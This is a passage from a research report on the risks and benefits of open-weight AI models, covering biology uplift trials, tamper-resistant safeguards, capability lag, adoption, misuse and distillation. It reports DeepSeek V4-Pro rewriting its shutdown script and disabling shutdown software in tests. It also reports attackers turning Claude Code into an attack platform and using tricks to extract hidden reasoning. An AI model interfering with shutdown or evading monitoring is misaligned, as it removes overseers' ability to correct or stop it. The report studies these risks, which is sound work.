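gpt-oss came closest to o3 on a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers pick up but rarely write down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 percentage points behind o3. Wallace and colleagues put the altered version one point ahead, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 ahead. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one, which may explain the difference.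 Some of the tests are uncertain by several points, so this result is best treated as a tie. On OpenAI's other biology tests, o3 was ahead. One of them asked models to find mistakes in 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had written from their own work and that were not available online. The top fifth of human experts scored at least 36.4 per cent, and no model scored that high.

The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of the open-weight models at biology, but rarely by much. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that it scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model on average. This overstates the difference, because OpenAI had given only its own model extra training in biology. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

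Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the tests, so by the end gpt-oss added less to what open models could already do than it would have a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues recognise that small increases from successive releases can add up, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

The hacking results are out of date. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed these failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Ordinary progress reduces such weaknesses, and models from 2026 are far better at hacking.

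OpenAI was judging its own product, which is a reason for caution. However, it showed an early draft to three outside reviewers and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing a maliciously altered version before release.

### Whether models help novices in a laboratory

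Researchers measure uplift by randomly giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how well each group does. They do this because a model's high score on a biology test does not mean that someone using it could do the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Of 153 novices, 77 could use language models from mid-2025 and 76 had the internet alone. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that form the core of a standard virology technique: growing cells, copying genetic material and producing a virus. Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three.

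The models clearly did not turn novices into competent virologists. But the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect, because few people in either group finished. Its margin of error ranges from the models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If thousands of people tried, even doubling a small chance of success would matter.

The study also found signs that the models helped modestly. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 51 of 64 with a model succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 without one. That difference was significant, but people who stayed may differ from those who left, and comparing several tasks makes it more likely that one difference will be significant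 by chance.

Models helped novices much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models got over 17 per cent of the answers right, against about 5 per cent for novices with only the internet. On a test of virology troubleshooting, those with models averaged 27.7 per cent and those without averaged 5.1 per cent. Wallace and colleagues found that human experts averaged 22 per cent on a version of the same test. So with a model, people with no training in virology could answer written virology questions about as well as virologists.

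The contrast most likely arises because laboratory work takes manual skill and practice, which a chatbot cannot supply. If so, written tests, including most of OpenAI's, overstate what a novice could do in a lab, and the tie between gpt-oss and o3 is less alarming than it looks.

Both trials compared people who had a model with people who had none, so they measured how much models help beyond internet access, not the marginal risk of releasing any one model's weights. The laboratory trial also tested models from mid-2025. The best open-weight models are now considerably more advanced, and the trial doesn't show how much they would help.

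### Safeguards that stay on the server

The first safeguards lost when weights are released are the filters on the developer's servers. In Concordia AI's November 2026 test of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, removing these filters raised the rate at which the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script from 12 to 40 per cent.

DeepSeek paid for the test, but Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran it, that the fee did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek did not revise or veto the findings. A company that wanted a flattering report would be unlikely to choose these terms or welcome the 40 per cent result.

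However, the researchers stress that the behaviour behind this figure appeared in scripted tests, not in live use (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*). They also tested the model from the outside, without altering its weights, so this was not a worst-case test like OpenAI's. Interfering with a shutdown is also a different danger from helping a criminal, because the model does it by itself.

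The results most directly affect people who run the model on their own machines. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) notes that the results raise questions for companies that prefer to do this. Such a company can install its own filters, and has good reason to after this test, but an attacker will not. DeepSeek's December policy requires tests without the filters before any open release. This is the right condition to test because many people will use the model that way.

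In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese AI-safety group had found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones. The model could still exploit gaps in monitoring and disable software meant to shut it down.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, where an attacker can recover it. A developer could instead prevent the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on the same general collection of text. For some models, they first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect biological terms. This removed 8.42 per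 cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage.

They tested what the models knew with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics close to the dangerous ones. The standard set of questions was easy to game by always picking the longest answer, which scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore discarded the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions.

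O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). The filtered models still resisted relearning it, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. They saw no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the word list was crude and also removed many harmless documents, so a model trained this way might be worse at ordinary biology in ways that standard tests do not detect.

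The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and did well when a question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. This is a serious gap, because many people now run models with a search tool attached. An additional safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined supplied text with further training. Filtering also seems to work poorly against harmful tendencies that require no specialised knowledge, such as abusive language.

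It is hard to say whether 10,000 training steps is a lot. O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for very little money. They think the real obstacle would be finding good training data, and they note that the dataset and questions behind this kind of test cost over $200,000. If they are right, restrictions on sharing biological data also help protect released models. In their later survey, Casper and colleagues are less sure that data would hold an attacker back much.

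According to the survey, inventors of safeguards often report that they hold for thousands of training examples or more, but even the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. This caution applies to *Deep Ignorance*, in which the inventors attacked their own safeguard. Casper and O'Brien led both that paper and the survey.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that the amount of filtering matters. The company removed about half of several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology performance between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been filtered this way. The remaining half of a large dataset is probably still enough for a model to learn from.

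### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers, unless the developer pays to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, presents a way to get both models from one training run. The method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

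For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a module, a small group of extra neurons in every layer of the model. When a piece of training text is about virology, the model uses both its general part and its virology module to predict the words. The module always learns from the result, but the general part learns only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Over many documents, most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. During ordinary text, the training program sometimes switches on a random module so that the general part learns to work well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of what the model knew about virology.

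The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a subject's module removed knowledge of that subject about as well as never training on it, and barely reduced general ability. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 16 possible models, while filtering the training data would take 16 runs.

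GRAM did better than filtering when many documents had no subject label, which is closer to real data. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of training an ordinary model needs to match it, so 0.5 means the model performs as well as an ordinary one halfway through training. With half the labels missing, filtered models still scored 0.85 on the subjects that filtering was meant to remove, because unlabelled documents had slipped through. GRAM scored 0.60, a clear improvement that still left much of the capability in place.

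This could let a developer publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to approved laboratories through a hosted service. Roland and colleagues mention publishing the weights without the module but did not test this on a real release, and the approach is probably some way off for several reasons.

Roland and colleagues' largest model had 5 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 320 times as many. They also tested resistance against a weak attacker, who had about half a million tokens of text to retrain with, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They found that removing knowledge works better as models grow, but only relative to an ordinary model of the same size. They acknowledge that the bigger models still did better than the smaller ones on the subjects they were supposed to have lost. That matters for misuse because an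 attacker cares how much help the model gives, not how it compares with a more knowledgeable version.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the tests measured how well the models predict text, not how well they do real tasks. Some dangerous knowledge may also be so mixed with general knowledge that no method can separate the two. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products and is not sure it ever will.

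### Protections that remain untested

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, several of which concern safeguards that nobody has properly tried. One is whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. GRAM had a cybersecurity module, but how well a model predicts the text of security papers doesn't show whether it can break into a network.

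No known safeguard against the use of search tools survives alteration of the model. It is also unclear how much a filtered model could achieve on a difficult project with such a tool. People who know a subject search for information about it better than beginners do, and the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still help. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on a large model.

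Most tests of resistance also use further training as the attack, but people change models in other ways, often for good reasons. AMD, for example, stored part of V4-Pro in a more compact format. Researchers have found that compressing a model or merging it with another can weaken its safety, but they have not tested the new resistance methods against deliberate attacks that use compression or merging.

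Other proposals would stop people from running the complete model freely. A developer could tie a model to approved chips or release it in encrypted form. Current encryption methods are practical for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has. Casper and colleagues doubt that either idea will suit more than a few specialized uses. They are also unsure whether anyone can make a released model resistant enough to seriously hinder misuse.

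### Attackers, later tools and defenders

All these experiments replace real attackers with assumed ones. Zhang argues that developers should specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, money, time, equipment and other infrastructure before they test. The experiments differ on nearly all of these, so their results cannot simply be combined. OpenAI assumed an expert team with a large budget, Roland and colleagues assumed a person with very little data, and the laboratory trial recruited beginners.

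The beginners may also be the wrong people to study. Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone contains more skilled people, such as a graduate student with laboratory experience and bad intentions. A trial that gave such people an altered model would be more informative than one with beginners, but harder to run safely.

Another problem is that the software around published weights improves over time, so a test before release gives only a minimum for what people will eventually be able to do with the model. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and say that more elaborate ones could have raised their scores. According to Zhang, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

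None of the experiments measured what defenders gain. Zhang suspects that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity, at least for now, because they need only one success and AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust in their most important systems. Experts in early polls lean the same way, but these are opinions rather than measurements. Researchers could run an uplift trial for defenders by giving some hospital security teams an open-weight model and others a hosted one, then counting how many flaws each group fixes in a month.

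## Measurements of open-weight models in use: capability gap, adoption and misuse

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It affects how much time a leading developer has for safety work and how long defenders have to prepare. Estimates for 2026 range from about three to eight months, partly because of differences in the tests used and partly because of differences in how the lag is calculated.

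### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest method is to take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, did this in June 2026 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model scored 51 on a general index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 60. The lag can stay the same while the best closed model pulls further ahead in ability, because it measures only the age of the closed model that the open one has matched.

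Scores are also uncertain. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on this index in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, which suggests that Kimi lagged by at least five months. But the plausible range for Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model then only two months old.

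Epoch AI handles this by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. By that rule, the best open models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. If Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap for the same models would be six months.

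Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models. The weaker private scores are plausibly due to open-model developers working harder to raise scores on public benchmarks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. Luck, however, tends to make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, as *How far behind are open models?* points out, and closed models tend to benefit more from this because testers usually run more of them.

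### The lag in hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025.

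The two ends of that range come from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The other is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about where Opus 4.5 had, a model released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the network attack, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking.

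AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. When a model stalls in a network, AISI also cannot tell whether it doesn't know how to break into the next machine or can't keep track of a long plan. The networks had no defenders watching them, so neither test measures success against a well-guarded target. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly.

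Most later tests on other subjects found longer lags than the general indexes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test on following furniture assembly from photographs. FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation of V4-Pro.

| Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| General index (Epoch AI) | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
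| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Several | About 7 months |
| US government evaluation (FutureSearch) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 months |

Open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, perhaps partly through distillation. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months is no shorter than AISI's July estimate, but the two used different tests, so we can't infer a trend from them. Four to seven months is a reasonable planning range for hacking, and the four-month estimate for general capabilities is more likely too short than too long.

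### What a few months buy

AI improves quickly enough that a lag of months is a sizeable difference in ability. One common measure of ability is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. If that length doubles every T months and open models are L months behind, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(L/T) times as long as the best open one. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research put both L and T for hacking at 5.7 months, so the factor is two. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time in February 2026 was 4.7 months. With that figure, a lag of four months gives a factor of 1.8 and a lag of seven gives 2.8.

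By this measure, a company or country that withholds its models therefore has one that is two or three times as capable as any available for download, for as long as it keeps improving at the same pace. But it keeps any particular level of capability to itself for only four to seven months. Other closed developers may reach that level sooner, and a foreign government may have undisclosed models.

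AISI describes those months as preparation time for defenders. If hospitals fixed a backlog of known software flaws at a steady rate and needed a year to finish, they would fix a third of the flaws in four months and 58 per cent in seven. That time is well worth having, because a point or two of extra protection mattered so much in the earlier hospital example.

Defenders also have to get their repairs to users, and a flaw can be most dangerous in the days just after they fix it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

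All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale. If its developer gives defenders access two months earlier, they have six to nine months before open models catch up instead of four to seven, assuming rivals learn nothing from the early version. Every published lag is based on past releases, but someone deciding today whether to withhold a model needs to know when open models will match it, which depends on future releases. AISI says its result does not predict how soon open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

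These calculations apply to a developer at the frontier. For a company that would otherwise publish its weights, the relevant gap is between its model and the next-best open model, which can be very small. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 thirteen days before Moonshot released Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. If Moonshot alone had kept its model closed, the public would still have had an open model about as good.

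### Downloads, derivatives and users

Most public figures on adoption come from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 language models there. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. A year earlier, the United States had led China by 177 million to 97 million. Chinese models took the lead in the summer of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen family, which accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads.

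The reversal was fast. The United States had more than 60 per cent of the national market before late 2022, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). For a while after ChatGPT appeared, the most popular open language models were French.

Counts of derivatives, models that people make by adapting an existing one, show the same pattern. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026, more than Google and Meta had combined. Including every model with a Qwen tag raised the count to over 200,000. By August, Hugging Face's stricter count had reached 151,448, according to Constellation Research, while Alibaba was claiming more than 300,000, as Fortune (2026) reports. These counts differ so much that a figure for Qwen derivatives is hard to interpret without knowing which count it comes from.

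Sources also disagree about downloads. Alibaba announced 3 billion in August, and Fortune describes these as coming from the previous six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade body CCPIT, calls them cumulative. It says they cover all platforms, and that Hugging Face alone recorded about 2.05 billion for Qwen in 2026. China's share is 56 per cent in Lambert and Brand's data but 41 per cent in Hugging Face's figures for the past year, at least partly because Hugging Face includes other kinds of model and uploads by individuals whose country it doesn't know.

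A download is also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's file, so an automatic test that fetches the same small model each night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand machines adds one. Small models receive most of the automatic traffic, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. When they compared models only with others of similar size, two American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer than expected.

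Chinese models also lead on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models and measures how much text they process. Among the ten most used open models there each month, the Chinese share rose from 2.8 per cent to over 70 per cent in 14 months. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users, but the data reflect actual use, so the Chinese lead is not just an artefact of nightly tests.

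There is less evidence about companies. More than 30 per cent of the 500 largest American companies have verified accounts on Hugging Face, but having an account doesn't show that a company uses an open model in its business. Individual cases are better evidence. For example, the American company Cursor built Composer, the model in its programming tool, by further training a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

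Governments use open releases to reduce their dependence on foreign providers. In 2025 South Korea chose five national champions, including LG's research arm and the internet company Naver, to build competitive models at home. In February 2026 three Korean models were simultaneously among the most popular on Hugging Face. Switzerland has a similar programme. Projects like these need their own data and computing power, which makes them a more demanding and rarer kind of adoption than downloading Qwen.

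### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

The commercial explanation is that free models bring in paying business. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Alibaba's releases as a strategy for building an ecosystem and infrastructure. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, distinguishes this from the strategy of publishing a few very strong models to gain credibility and attract customers to hosted services. Alibaba has published hundreds of Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Withholding these models fits a commercial motive better than a principled commitment to open weights.

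*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) links the trend to American pressure instead. This is plausible, because a company that cannot buy enough chips to serve the world from its own data centres can still win users abroad by letting them run the model themselves. Foreign customers who would hesitate to send data to a server in China may also accept a model they can run on their own servers.

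Imitation of DeepSeek seems the best explanation for some Chinese companies' sudden shift to open releases in 2025. DeepSeek released R1, a successful open model, that January, and Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes Baidu and Moonshot moving from mostly closed to open releases in the following months. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models or other releases in 2025. Chip controls began in 2022, too early to explain this timing, though chip shortages seem to have made openness more attractive. The Chinese government has at least not obstructed the shift, since its proposed export rules would approve open-source technology automatically.

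If companies release model weights mainly to win customers, they may stop releasing the weights of their best models once they have enough customers or run short of money. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight labs to run into funding trouble as early as late 2026.

### Recorded misuse

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI agents. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is probably the clearest official statement connecting open models with real attacks. It attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

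The "or" in that phrase makes the harm from open weights hard to estimate. The resellers sell access to hosted models, which may well be closed, and the NCSC does not say, and may not know, how many attackers use which. The commands a victim's security team sees on its network usually look the same whichever model wrote them. A provider can search its logs for an attack, but nobody keeps logs for a model on the attacker's own machine.

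The agency also describes the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. So AI has probably increased the number of attempted break-ins more than their sophistication. That matches the hospital example, in which the release changed only the number of attempts.

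Misuse is better documented for closed models than for open ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising a year of Anthropic's misuse reports, describes a state-sponsored group that connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to other software and turned it into an autonomous attack platform. Safeguards and monitoring evidently did not stop a capable attacker from getting that far. The firm adds that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid detection. Counting known cases would therefore overstate misuse of closed models relative to open ones.

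Sexual images are easier to trace to open releases, because people who adapt an image model often publish the result and name the original. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models adapted from the open image models Stable Diffusion and Flux to imitate particular people. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times, and 96 per cent of them targeted women. Many showed signs of being intended for making intimate images without consent. This evidence is much stronger than any available for hacking, and it is consistent with the 2024 judgement of Kapoor and colleagues that open models added considerable risk in this area. The study did not measure how many images people made with the models or how many people those images harmed.

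### Measured benefits

Scientists use open-weight models heavily. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that they accounted for 59.3 per cent of model uses in language-model research papers that compared several model families. Papers that used only one family are a better guide to researchers' preferences. Qwen was used in 22 per cent of those papers and made up half of the open-weight choices, which implies that about 44 per cent chose an open-weight model. Some of this work would be impossible through a hosted service, including part of the safety research at AISI, whose staff need access to the weights.

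Open models are also cheaper to use. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $0.28 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much. The saving was much smaller with GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These figures reflect advertised prices, not the cost of running the models. Criminals pay the same low prices as legitimate users, and low cost is one of the NCSC's concerns.

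Running a model privately, a benefit the July 2026 letter stressed, does not require unusual hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. We don't know how many organisations run models privately, for the same reason we don't know how much private misuse there is.

Defenders have also used open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. One breach is too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

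The evidence on languages is the weakest. Hugging Face finds that models and datasets are mostly popular in the regions that produced them, and that developers often pick those that best represent their own language. This suggests local models meet a need that large foreign companies have not, but it doesn't show that they handle a language such as Korean better than the best closed models.

### What would have happened with closed weights

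None of these figures measures what open weights have caused, because none compares the world as it is with one in which developers had kept the weights closed. If Qwen had been closed, some of the researchers who used it would have chosen Google's Gemma or paid for a hosted model, and science would have lost only whatever advantage Qwen had over those alternatives. Without open weights, some of the attackers in the NCSC's account would have gone to the resellers.

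Comparing the months before and after a release does not isolate its effect either. Companies release models when they have something good, often within weeks of a rival, and closed models improve at the same time. The rise in attacks in September 2026 followed new open models, new closed models and new hacking software, and their effects cannot be separated on a graph of attacks.

Some evidence suggests that people switch easily between open models. In January 2025 Meta's models had 37.4 per cent of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand recorded on OpenRouter. A year later they had none, while DeepSeek and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had well over half between them. Closing one family of models would therefore probably disrupt most users little and stop few attackers. Closing all of them would leave both groups with only older copies and hosted services, and the download figures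 don't show how many would manage with those.

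## How withheld knowledge gets out: distillation, theft and rediscovery

When a company keeps its model's weights closed, rivals can still train on the answers it sells, and somebody might break into the computers that store the weights. Launching a product also shows every other laboratory what is possible. Most of the evidence on how much knowledge gets out in these ways comes from American AI companies, which want protection from rivals, and from two governments in dispute with each other.

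### How one model learns from another's answers

In the original form of distillation, which three Google researchers described in 2015, engineers train a smaller "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a hosted model cannot see enough of those probabilities to do this, so people now use the term for a cruder method, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. A developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the written answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest word by word.

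Distillation saves computing because the teacher model has already searched for good solutions. A model that learns a hard skill by trial and error has to make many attempts at each problem and may learn from each one only whether the final answer was right, while a model that copies a good solution is corrected at every word. DeepSeek compared the two methods in its January 2025 paper on R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, using copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The copy trained by trial and error scored 47 per cent on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the copy trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 per cent.

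The student still has to learn language and general knowledge from a huge body of text first, so distillation only shortens the later stages of training. Interconnects adds that the best models now also need a lot of training on their own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace, and that a teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic alleged in 2026

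On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News International, OpenAI wrote that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had hidden where their requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically.

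On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of making more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million more through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, it was accusing seven companies (Anthropic, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

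| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Daily average in the September figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million in 17 days | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days | 20,000 |
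| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

The main target was Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before it answers. Anthropic hides the full version because it makes excellent training material. According to Anthropic, one company tested over 12,000 requests, each using a different trick to reveal the full reasoning. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work.

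These counts include exchanges that were not training examples. Some of the relayed requests only served a customer, and Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. In February Interconnects, whose author builds open models, estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, compared with 20 billion in a similar training set for the American open model Olmo 3. It doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' later-stage training, and called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. If the September figures are right, that last judgment is out of date, because by July DeepSeek was making nearly six times as many exchanges every day.

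### What the accused answered and what outsiders could check

Chinese replies have mostly been general. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about the OpenAI memo. Alibaba had not answered the state newspaper Global Times by the time the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes an expert, Tian Feng, who attributed the claims to anxiety about American dominance and noted that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. China's commerce ministry called the American government's version of the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

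Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. In Moonshot's case, the details matched the public profiles of senior staff. That would be strong evidence, but the public cannot inspect Anthropic's logs. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Researchers objected that there was no evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

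On 8 September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), backed the accusation in a joint advisory. They named six companies and called distillation the core of those companies' development, a much stronger claim than the one Interconnects had accepted. Release dates cast doubt on part of that claim. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but eight of them came out after R1. Those eight may have helped with later versions, but not with the original. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone train on it. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5, whereas Anthropic mentions Fable in only one distillation case, an attempt that Z.ai abandoned.

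Chinese companies very likely distilled American models on a large scale, since several American developers describe similar methods in detail. How much this improved the Chinese models is unknown. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, which only the accused companies can do.

### The law on distillation

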